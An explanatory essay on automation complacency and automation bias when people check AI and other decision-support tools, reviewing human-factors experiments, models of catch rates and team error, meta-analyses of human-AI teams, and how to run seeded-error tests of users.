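# Automation complacency in AI decision support: design, testing and responsibility

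## Why people stop checking a tool that is usually right

Automation complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, usually after it has performed well for a while. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, first examined it in aircraft cockpits and control rooms. It now concerns anyone who remains responsible for the result when software offers a diagnosis, steers a car or drafts an analysis, and most of these people know that the software can be wrong.

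Hospital electrocardiographs print a computer's reading of the heart rhythm next to the trace, and physicians learn to treat that reading as provisional. *Misdiagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation and Its Clinical Consequences* (Bogun and colleagues, 2004) describes 382 patients in whom the software had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that doctors often treat with blood thinners. The physician who ordered the test did not correct the reading for 92 of these patients, some of whom received drugs they did not need.

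Walter Huang commuted through Silicon Valley in a Tesla whose Autopilot steered and controlled speed under his supervision. He had told his family that the car tended to veer toward the barrier at one highway exit. On 23 March 2018 it veered there again, he did not take the wheel, and the crash killed him. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him.

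The third case did no physical harm. In October 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay the government part of its fee for a report on welfare compliance, after an academic found that the report cited works that do not exist and attributed a made-up quotation to a court judgment. Deloitte had used a language model for part of the work. Nearly all consultants in 2025 must have known that language models invent references.

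### The terms

Complacency means checking too little, as when the physician only glances at the trace or skips it. Automation bias means giving automated advice more weight than the other evidence justifies. A physician with this bias may study the trace, see a regular rhythm, and still side with the software. Overreliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, whatever the cause, so it also covers a physician who looked carefully but lacked the skill to see the error. Complacency can exist without overreliance while the software is making no mistakes, which is one reason it can go unnoticed for years.

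The resulting errors take two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as prescribing for a rhythm disorder that the patient does not have. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it.

Complacency can lead to commission errors as well as omission errors. Someone who obeys a wrong instruction without checking the gauge that contradicts it has made a commission error, and the cause may be complacency. Despite this overlap, *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, roughly paired commission errors with bias and omission errors with complacency. In their experiment, participants got used to a decision aid that worked correctly. When it failed for the first time, it gave wrong advice to one group and no advice to another. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more than missing advice.

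### Attention fades, and attention moves

In the Second World War, radar operators on anti-submarine patrol missed more echoes the longer they had been on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory and published the results in 1948. His participants spent two hours watching a pointer step around a blank clock face once a second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened twelve times in each half-hour. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the later ones. This decline in detecting rare signals over the course of a watch is called the vigilance decrement.

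Psychologists disagree about why attention declines during monitoring. Grier et al. (2003) argue that watching is hard work and that prolonged effort drains the capacity to attend, contrary to the natural guess that a dull task lets the mind go idle. They point out that people on watch report a substantial workload and grow restless, tired and prone to headaches as the session goes on. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that attentional capacity itself shrinks when a task demands too little. The cause determines whether someone monitoring a tool needs a rest or more to do.

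Neither theory fits the typical user of a decision aid very well, because that user is busy with other tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested people in this situation. Forty participants flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine corrected a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes.

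After about 20 minutes, people using a routine whose reliability alternated caught about 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while people using a routine with constant reliability caught about 33%. When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the steering and fuel tasks, leaving only the gauges to watch, people detected the failures very efficiently whether the routine's reliability alternated or stayed constant.

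If fatigue or boredom fully explained complacency, people with nothing to do but watch should have done worst, and they did not. A better explanation is that an operator with three tasks has a fixed amount of time to look at them and learns where looking is most needed. At first the operator checks the gauges regularly. Over the first quarter of an hour, the operator learns that the gauges usually need no intervention, while the aircraft drifts off course within seconds of neglect, and so looks less at the gauges and more at the steering. A malfunction can then begin and end between glances at the gauges. An aid whose performance keeps changing interrupts this learning, which would explain why people kept looking under the alternating routine, although it was on average no more reliable than the constant ones.

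### Rare errors are harder to find even when people look

The routine in that experiment missed at least one malfunction in eight. A tool that people would pay for errs much less often, and that rarity itself makes errors harder to spot, even for people looking straight at the evidence.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, a rough imitation of an airport X-ray. Searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, even though the pictures were no harder. Searchers who seldom find anything give up on each picture sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Part of the effect is haste, at least in easier displays, where people allowed to correct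 their last response catch many of their own misses.

Trained professionals show the same pattern. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had expert mammogram readers examine the same cases twice, once mixed into ordinary screening work, where cancer is very rare, and once in a session where cancers were common. The readers missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% of the same cancers in the other session. Extreme rarity makes detection even worse. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed play in a phone game that imitates baggage screening. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of bags and 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

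For someone who checks a tool, the tool's wrong outputs are the rare targets. If people caught them at the rates Wolfe and colleagues measured, then over 1,000 outputs a tool that is wrong half the time would leave 35 errors uncaught, one that is wrong one time in ten would leave 16, and one that is wrong one time in a hundred would leave 3. Applying those rates here is a large assumption, since reading a contract summary differs from searching a picture. The most reliable tool would still let the fewest errors through, but the catch rate, the share of the tool's wrong outputs that the user detects and corrects, would fall from 93% to 70%. A designer who measures the catch rate on a bad early version and assumes it will hold for a good version will overestimate the share of errors that users catch.

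### People with correct instruments in front of them

The experiments so far concern failures to notice. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a simulated-flight experiment that also tested what people do when a tool gives them a wrong instruction. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

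Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a correct gauge or map was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Too much faith in the aid does not explain this, because students guessed that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Errors of both kinds were more common among students who thought the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. It seems that a person can be fairly sceptical of a tool and still treat the job as the tool's responsibility.

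The aid also improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it, because they did much better on the 88 events that it handled properly. The students were working for course credit, and an aid that goes wrong on 12 events in 100 is poor by current standards, so the exact rates should not be applied to hospitals. The comparison on identical events is still convincing. When an aid was supposed to monitor the gauges, students failed to read ones that unaided students read almost perfectly.

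Professionals have done no better in a simulator. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, every airline pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, although the other engine indications did not support the warning. About two thirds of them later remembered at least one confirming sign that had never appeared.

### Complacency and bias as one problem of attention

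Those false memories make it hard to separate failing to look from weighing badly, because the pilots may have looked at the engine display without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the separate literatures on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap, with attention central to both.

On one account, three kinds of conditions determine how much attention a person gives to the evidence behind an automated output: traits of the person, such as a general readiness to trust machines; the situation, above all how many other tasks compete for attention; and the system, including how reliable and consistent it is. When attention drops, the person may not look at the raw evidence at all, or may look too shallowly to notice a contradiction. In the second case, the person makes a wrong decision even though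 they would appear, from eye-tracking data, to have checked the evidence.

A feedback loop then keeps attention low. Because the system is usually right, skipping a check usually does no harm, and each harmless skip makes the next check easier to skip. Noticing a failure raises the user's attention for a while, but this seldom happens with a very reliable tool. A failure the user misses has no such effect unless somebody reports it back.

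Parasuraman and Manzey also reached a discouraging conclusion about remedies. Experts show complacency as novices do, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias affects experts and teams too, and they write that training or instructions cannot prevent it. (Trials with physicians point the same way on experience.)

Training can reduce some of these errors, as a second experiment in Skitka's NASA report shows. It put 144 students through a similar simulation, some alone and some in crews of two. Explaining in advance what commission and omission errors are, and how people come to make them, reduced the first kind by about a third. Students with that training followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions from the aid, against 3.84 with ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly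 reduce errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction or having a second crew member share the monitoring. A disclaimer under a chat window is roughly the same kind of general reminder to be careful.

### Whether checking less is a mistake

A person who stops checking a tool that rarely goes wrong may be using their time well, because attention is limited and checking takes time. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor industrial plant, raised this objection to the charge of complacency for years. He and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Complacency*.

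He argues that a missed signal does not prove that an operator checked too rarely. An operator with many displays can look at only one at a time, so even a perfect schedule of glances will miss some signals. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked, given how often the display goes wrong and how serious a miss would be, and then show that the operator looked less often than that.

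For a single output the calculation is short. Let *p* be the probability that the output is wrong, *d* the probability that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes one minute and finds 80% of errors. If an uncaught error takes an hour to fix, checking saves time only when more than about one output in 48 is wrong, so a user who doesn't check a tool that errs once in a hundred is behaving sensibly. If an uncaught error takes a 40-hour week to fix, checking saves time at any error rate above about one in 1,900, and the same user is now complacent. We therefore can't judge complacency from how often somebody checks unless we also know the tool's error rate, how long a check takes, what share of errors it finds and how long an uncaught error takes to fix.

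However, the person who checks bears *c*, while often someone else suffers *L*. A physician who skips the check saves a minute, but the patient may take an unnecessary blood thinner. Checking less to save effort can therefore be rational for the user and still be unacceptable, because the stakes may warrant more checking.

Several findings support Moray's view. The mammogram researchers think the tendency to miss rare targets is probably adaptive in most circumstances, and harmful mainly in tasks such as screening, where rare targets matter enormously. Skitka's students who relied on the aid scored higher overall than unaided students who read every gauge. Alberdi et al. (2009) add that complacency is often just the first explanation that comes to mind. How well a person uses a computer's help depends on how the case, the person's skill and the tool's design interact, so an apparent lapse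 of effort may be a wrong judgement in a difficult and uncertain case.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* takes up Moray's challenge by setting out the best pattern of glances for a flight simulation with one automated task and assigning a penalty to departures from it. The best pattern was the same whatever the automation's reliability. People who had worked with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty than the best pattern. This result depends on the penalty the modellers chose for a miss, and it covers only one simulation. However, the study compares people's monitoring with a stated optimum, which experiments that only count missed failures do not do.

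Moray is right that low checking alone does not prove complacency. Anyone who claims it does needs to estimate the error rate, the time and effort a check takes, and how much harm a missed error could do. But he has not shown that people generally check as much as they should. They get little of the feedback that would teach them how much to check, because the errors they miss look to them like successes.

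### A known error rate does not point to the error

Users who know only a tool's general error rate can't tell which answers to check. If the tool is wrong once in 50 times, then as far as they know, each answer has the same 2% chance of being wrong, so they can either check all 50 or check some at random. Checking one in five at random catches, on average, at most one error in five. To do better, they need a cue to which answers are more likely to be wrong.

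Ron McLeod, a retired human-factors specialist, described the problem as a driver in a 2026 interview with Knowable Magazine. A 70-mile-an-hour road near his home has a sharp bend where the speed drops to 40. He knows the bend is coming, but not whether his self-driving car will detect it or slow down for ice. He has to keep deciding whether to step in, even though he has nothing to occupy his mind while the car drives well.

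An AI system's stated confidence may be a poor guide to when its answers need checking. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) paired 23 experienced quiz players with AI teammates in a tournament. The players agreed on their own answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then made the final choice. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. One system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Across the tournament, when humans and AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers did hardly better than chance. The features that made players trust an explanation, such as quotations, also differed from the features associated with a correct answer.

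These players were not complacent. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI suggestion in only 1.7% of cases, and more often failed to take up a correct suggestion when their own answer was wrong (3.9%). They were experts, they were competing, and they had committed themselves to an answer before they saw the AI's. Disagreement between the two answers was their cue for where to look. This cue worked less well when one AI teammate repeated their mistake, and they failed to take up the correct alternative in 64.5% of those cases.

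Many users of AI have no answer of their own to compare with the AI's. According to McLeod in the same interview, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School built an AI that gave wrong answers, and people accepted those answers more than half the time. This figure cannot be compared with the quiz percentages because the tasks and the ways of counting differ. Stein's opinion essay *When the Machine Is Usually Right* gives a plausible reason why people accept such answers. In it, an invented office worker asks an AI assistant whether a contract clause is enforceable and sees the notice that the tool can make mistakes. But the worker lacks a lawyer's sense of what a sound answer looks like, so nothing in the text seems suspicious, and a proper check could take longer than the whole task did.

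## Estimating how many errors will get through

A designer can estimate how much harm these lapses will do before building anything, using three rates and some arithmetic. Suppose that a tool answers every case and a person either accepts its answer or replaces it. The final answer is wrong if the tool errs and the person accepts the error, or if the tool is right and the person overrides it. So

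team error rate = P(tool wrong) × P(user accepts, given that the tool is wrong) + P(tool right) × P(user wrongly overrides, given that the tool is right).

With *p* for the tool's error rate, *k* for the catch rate and *o* for the rate of wrongful overrides, this becomes

*E* = *p*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *p*)*o*.

The catch rate depends on how often and how well people check. Someone who checks one output in five at random and spots 80% of the errors in those has a catch rate of 16%.

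The formula simplifies by treating every answer as right or wrong and every error as equally harmful. It also assumes that anyone who spots an error replaces it with the right answer, and that the three rates stay the same across cases and over time.

People's accuracy on the task unaided is not a reliable estimate of their catch rate. Someone who gets 92% of cases right alone may catch far fewer than 92% of the tool's errors, because the tool may go wrong on the same cases that people find hard. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) makes the general point that the value of combining two judges depends on how accurate each is when the other is wrong, which cannot be worked out from their separate accuracies alone.

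### A better tool with more uncaught errors

In this invented example, an older tool is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, and its users catch 60% of the errors, so 20 of the 50 get through. A newer tool is wrong in 3% of the same cases, but its users have come to trust it and catch only 10% of the errors, so 27 of the 30 get through.

In general, the more accurate tool leaves more uncaught errors whenever

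*p*₂(1 − *k*₂) > *p*₁(1 − *k*₁),

where 1 marks the older tool and 2 the newer. In other words, the share of errors that users accept must grow by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Here the error rate shrinks by a factor of 1.67, while the accepted share grows from 40% to 90%, a factor of 2.25. For the upgrade to break even, users would have to keep catching at least a third of the errors. If the newer tool were wrong in fewer than 2% of cases, it would beat the older one on this count even if nobody checked it at all.

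A fall from 60% to 10% is steep. In the visual searches described earlier, the share of targets that people missed rose less than twofold when targets became ten times rarer. Switching to a better tool is therefore unlikely to result in more errors getting through merely because errors are rarer. People would also have to check the tool's output much less often.

### Counting wrongful overrides

A catch rate means little by itself, since a user who rejects every output catches every error. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) therefore holds the false alarm rate fixed in its model of error detection.

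Suppose also that users override 2% of the older tool's right answers and 1% of the newer tool's, and that a person working alone gets 8% of cases wrong.

| Per 1,000 cases (invented) | Older tool | Newer tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool's errors | 50 | 30 |
| Errors that users catch | 30 | 3 |
| Errors that users accept | 20 | 27 |
| Errors that users introduce | 19 | 10 |
| Team's errors | 39 | 37 |
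| Errors of a person alone | 80 | 80 |

The team with the newer tool now makes slightly fewer errors than the other team, because people who seldom check the tool's answers have few chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. Both teams do much better than a person alone. However, the newer tool would have made only 30 errors by itself, compared with 37 with its users, who corrected 3 answers and changed 10 from right to wrong.

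A team makes fewer errors than its tool alone only when users remove more errors than they add, that is, when *pk* > (1 − *p*)*o*. With the older tool, users could wrongly override up to about 3% of right answers before they added more errors than they removed. With the newer one, the limit is about 0.3%.

These counts aren't enough to decide whether to remove the person, because the errors may differ in harm. The three errors the person catches might each have killed a patient, while the ten they introduce might each waste an hour. A designer who knows the harms should multiply each term of the formula by the corresponding harm.

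### When a check pays, and for whom

The earlier rule, that a check is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, also applies to the newer tool. Suppose that checking an output takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors, and that an uncaught error takes ten hours to fix. At the tool's 3% error rate, a check then saves an average of 0.03 × 0.8 × 600 = 14.4 minutes of correction time. If checking also leads the user to override 1% of right answers, at the same ten hours each, the average saving falls by 5.8 minutes to 8.6, which is still more than the five minutes spent checking.

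People can also choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice for a user who counts all the costs, including those that fall on others. Finding an error that is present takes *t* minutes on average, and the chance of finding it in the next minute does not depend on how long the user has already looked. Another minute is worth spending until the probability that an undetected error remains falls to

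*t* / (*L* − *R*),

where *L* is the loss from an uncaught error and *R* the time to repair one that the user finds. With five minutes to find an error, ten to repair it and ten hours lost if it gets through, the threshold is 0.85%.

This threshold does not depend on the tool's error rate. A user who follows the rule lets through about 8.5 errors per 1,000 outputs whether the tool is wrong in 5% of cases or 3%, and the better tool only makes the work faster. Fewer errors get through once the tool's error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point the user should stop checking. The exact result depends on the assumptions. For example, if the user stops at the first error found, slightly more errors get through as the tool improves.

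Something else must therefore cause the jump in the invented example, and users overestimating the tool would do so. In Lijo's model, someone who underestimates a tool's error rate by a factor of ten saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, provided the true error rate is above 8.5%. Someone who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only 7 minutes. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion from a model of workers who divide limited effort among projects. A more capable AI raises total performance when workers judge it correctly, but can lower performance over some range when they overestimate it. Both results are theoretical, and Lijo tested the prediction only on an AI reviewer, which is weak evidence about people.

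Users who bear little of the loss have a simpler reason to check too little. If the user in the five-minute example bears a tenth of the loss, a check takes them five minutes and brings them a benefit worth 1.4 minutes, before subtracting any harm from wrongful overrides. They would have to bear more than a third of the loss for a check to be worth their time. Some courts make a similar comparison when they use the negligence formula, but they count other people's losses in full.

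People do seem to respond to how much effort checking takes. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations kept people from accepting wrong advice only if they made checking easier or more worthwhile.

Correcting the incentive by paying reviewers for accuracy gets more expensive as the tool improves, as Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. A reviewer's effort changes the result only when the tool is wrong. If the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, effort is a tenth as likely to earn a bonus for a correct answer, so the bonus must be ten times larger to motivate the same effort. Better payment rules slow this growth, but no rule based only on accuracy stops it. They propose inserting some wrong outputs on purpose and paying a bonus for correcting them, so that the reward depends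 on how many errors the employer inserts. However, *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that even motivated reviewers can check only a limited amount.

Advice can lead to worse decisions even when the user understands the tool perfectly. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a rational person who receives advice, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. They judge the final decision without counting the effort of gathering information, since often only the decision maker bears it. Advice never makes decisions worse on average when only two states of the world are possible, such as diseased or healthy, but it can when there are three. In their medical example, a treatment helps severe cases a lot and mild cases a little, but harms patients with a third condition. Advice can make a physician confident enough to skip a test that would have helped the patient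 more than the advice did. A designer who tests a tool only on yes-or-no questions could miss this problem.

### Catch rates change with use

The formula estimates the errors getting through at a single point in time. If the catch rate for the older tool fell from 60% to 30% over six months, the errors getting through would rise from 20 to 35 per 1,000, even though the tool had not changed.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates how such a fall could happen. In each of 100 rounds, 400 simulated workers do a task alone, accept an AI's answer, or verify it, and then update their opinion of the AI. Only those who verify the answer learn how good it was, while those who accept it unchecked get a less precise and more favorable impression.

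Learning from one another's experience made the workers' opinions more alike but did not increase their average reliance on the AI. Their reliance rose when they saw colleagues accept answers unchecked, because this made doing the same more attractive. As Biswas strengthened this influence, the share of tasks on which workers verified the answer fell from 29% to 0.2%. With a weak AI, hard tasks and moderate peer influence, workers verified only 4% of the time. Reducing the effort of verification to a quarter raised this to 12%, while making colleagues' verification highly visible raised it to nearly 100%.

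Biswas did not fit the simulation to data, so these percentages are not predictions for a real office. The result about visibility is worth testing, since it suggests that making checks easier may not be enough where skipping them looks normal. A model by de Véricourt and Gurkan, summarised by Qi and Wang, suggests that people who supervise a machine may also never learn whether it is better than they are, because they see too few of the outcomes needed to judge.

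People's judgement can also improve with use when they see results. In the quiz tournament run by Gor and colleagues, players could watch how their AI teammates performed. Over successive rounds, the share of wrong team answers on questions they discussed fell from 28% to 18%.

### What experiments on human–AI teams have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known comparison of human-AI teams with their members working alone. It pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It uses Hedges' *g*, which expresses differences in performance in standard deviations, so that studies with different scales can be combined.

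Teams of a person and an AI did better than the person alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). They did worse than the better member in tasks where people chose among fixed options (−0.27). They did better in tasks where people created something open-ended, such as text or an image (0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes this gain could have been chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Teams tended to beat both members when the person was better than the AI (0.46), and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better (−0.54).

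Two examples from Vaccaro and colleagues, both from one set of experiments, illustrate the formula. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the team 69%, so users introduced four more errors per hundred reviews than they removed. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the team 90%, so users removed 17 more errors per hundred than they introduced, perhaps because people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

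Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative systems. The pooled effect of combining people with AI was 0.53 compared with people alone, and −0.35 compared with whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human checks were small. Still, these studies are almost entirely separate from the earlier ones and show the same pattern.

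The pattern may partly reflect how researchers run these experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 review and found that only 10 included conditions that told participants the right answer afterwards. When people got AI explanations without this feedback, human–AI teams did worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.31). With both, the estimate was positive (0.3) but too uncertain to rule out zero. No study had deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the contrast.

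Individual tools can also do better than the average. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps people review court rulings against parties who did not respond to a claim. On its own, the tool outperformed unaided reviewers on every legal requirement, and reviewers using it generally did better still. They accepted some wrong recommendations but gained more from the correct ones than they lost from the wrong ones.

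A designer can't use any of these averages to estimate what share of errors users will catch. The studies differ greatly, and the same pooled effect could result from users missing errors or rejecting good advice.

### What a designer has to measure

- The tool's error rate on the cases it will actually receive. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, and so that people may stop checking, a team would need 352 fully checked outputs in a row without an error.
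- The catch rate of the intended users, at a realistic workload and error rate. A tool that is wrong 3% of the time makes about 30 errors in 1,000 outputs, and a catch rate of 50% measured on 30 errors could really be anywhere from about 32% to 68%. Testers therefore insert extra errors on purpose.
- How often the same users override right answers.
- How often people get the same cases wrong without the tool.
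- How long a check takes, what an uncaught error costs, and who pays for each.
- How the catch rate and the override rate change after months of use.

Before a prototype exists, the designer can only try a range of values for how well reviewers will perform and see whether the decision changes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) does this for a proposed system that would flag mistakes in US food-assistance payments for human reviewers. The simulation varied the share of correctly flagged errors that reviewers fix from 60% to 100%. If reviewers relied on the AI's flags alone, between 17 and 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors. If they combined the flags with ordinary review, between 24 and 27 did. Adding ordinary review therefore made more difference than raising the share of errors fixed from 60% to 100%.

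## Testing users with deliberately wrong advice

Once a prototype exists, a designer can measure the catch rate with a seeded-error test. People work through cases using the tool's advice, but the testers have deliberately made some of that advice wrong. The testers know where the errors are, so they can count the errors that people correct. Waiting for the tool to make its own errors takes much longer, and someone has to check every output to find them.

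### Setting up the test

The most realistic errors are the ones the tool makes itself. Testers can run it on past cases with known answers and reuse its mistakes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, did this in an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Their model classified 86% of reviews correctly, but they gave each participant eight reviews that it had got right and eight that it had got wrong. If a tool is too new to have a record, testers have to write the errors themselves, and these may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Either way, a specialist should confirm that a careful user could find each error from the material in the case, because missing an error that nobody could find is not evidence of poor checking.

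The errors in a test should also follow the same pattern as the real tool's errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which nobody can tell apart from correct answers, from systematic ones, which people can learn to recognise. An experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* used systematic errors. A simulated AI classified 60 tissue samples and got 10 wrong, always the ones with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells, so an attentive participant could work out where it failed. A test should include cases where the tool overlooks a problem and cases where it gives wrong advice, since people may catch one kind of error much more often than the other.

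Each case needs a version with correct advice, a version with wrong advice and a version with no advice. Each participant sees each case once, in a randomly chosen version, and each version appears equally often across all participants. Otherwise, the difficulty of the cases could be mistaken for an effect of the advice. If wrong advice always came with the hardest cases, participants would do badly on them regardless of the advice.

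The cases without advice form the unaided arm. Comparing them with the wrong-advice cases shows how much harm an error does, and comparing them with the correct-advice cases shows how much the tool helps. If mixing aided and unaided cases would feel strange to users, a separate group can do the unaided ones.

Participants should know that the tool can err, as they would at work, but not how many errors the testers have planted. The people who score the answers should not know what advice the tool gave in each case. Free-text answers can reveal the advice when a participant copies the tool's wording, so answers with fixed options are safer.

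Participants also need the time pressure and competing tasks that they have at work. A test without them will probably overstate the catch rate, because people miss more errors when other tasks compete for their attention. A test on a tool that participants have never used will probably overstate it too, because people grow more complacent after a tool has performed well for a while. Testers can reduce this effect by starting with a run of correct outputs. Matching the error rate of real use is much harder, and in most of the tests described below, the testers did not try.

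### What to count

The catch rate alone does not distinguish people the tool misled from people who would have got the case wrong anyway. To tell them apart, Schemmer and colleagues asked participants for an answer before the advice and another after it. When the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right, there are four possible results.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Result |
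| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |

They define two measures from these counts:

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

relative AI reliance = correct reliance on the AI ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice.

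The rate at which people switch from a right answer to a wrong one is one minus relative self-reliance. The measure excludes cases in which the first answer agrees with the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the tool or on themselves.

Relative self-reliance relates to the catch rate *k* as follows. Let *a* be the share of the tool's wrong outputs for which the user's first answer was right, *s* relative self-reliance, and *r* the share of the remaining wrong outputs that the user corrects anyway. Then

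*k* = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *r*.

Suppose the tool is wrong on 100 cases. A user is right at first on 60 of them and sticks to the right answer on 45, so *s* is 75%. The user also corrects 4 of the other 40, for a catch rate of 49%. A better way of presenting the advice might raise *s*, but users would have to get better at the task itself to raise *a*.

A tester has to look at both of Schemmer's measures, because high relative self-reliance alone can be mistaken for good judgement. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw no explanations for the AI's advice had a relative self-reliance of 72% but a relative AI reliance of only 30%. They mostly kept their first answer whether or not the advice was right, and their accuracy went from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it.

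Asking users for a first answer before they see the advice is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes them think first. The measured catch rate may therefore be too high for a tool that shows its advice at once. Testers of such a tool can leave out the first answer and use the unaided arm to estimate *a* for the group as a whole.

### The trial with AI-trained physicians

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a seeded-error test of ChatGPT's advice to physicians in Pakistan, and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from short written descriptions, or vignettes. They could consult conventional resources and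 recommendations from GPT-4o. For 22 randomly chosen physicians, the recommendations for three of the vignettes contained deliberate errors. The other 22 received GPT-4o's recommendations unaltered.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Under the scoring plan in the registry entry for *Trust or Verify?*, participants earned points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps.

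Physicians who received unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9%, and those who received some wrong advice averaged 73.3%, a raw difference of 11.6 points. The trial's headline figure is an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), but the abstract does not list the factors used in the adjustment. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the other group, a raw difference of 14.4 points and an adjusted difference of 18.3.

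These averages understate the effect of wrong advice because they include the three vignettes on which both groups had unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians with wrong advice scored about 62% on the other three, 23 points below the comparison group. The averages also include physicians who never saw the wrong advice, since only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial can't show whether the course on AI helped, since everyone had taken it.

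Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result shows the effect of wrong information, not automation bias. A physician who hears a wrong diagnosis from a respected colleague may also do worse. An additional trial arm could settle this by presenting the same wrong recommendations as a colleague's opinion. If scores fell just as far in that arm, the automated source would not be the cause. Any further fall under ChatGPT's name would be automation bias in the sense the objection requires.

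Advice that is usually right deserves some weight, so even a physician who weighed it perfectly would sometimes follow it when it was wrong. To show bias, a tester has to show that people gave the advice more weight than it deserved. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a benchmark for this. Testers record each person's prediction before showing them the advice, calculate how accurate the best possible combination of the prediction and the advice would be, and compare the accuracy of people's final decisions with that figure.

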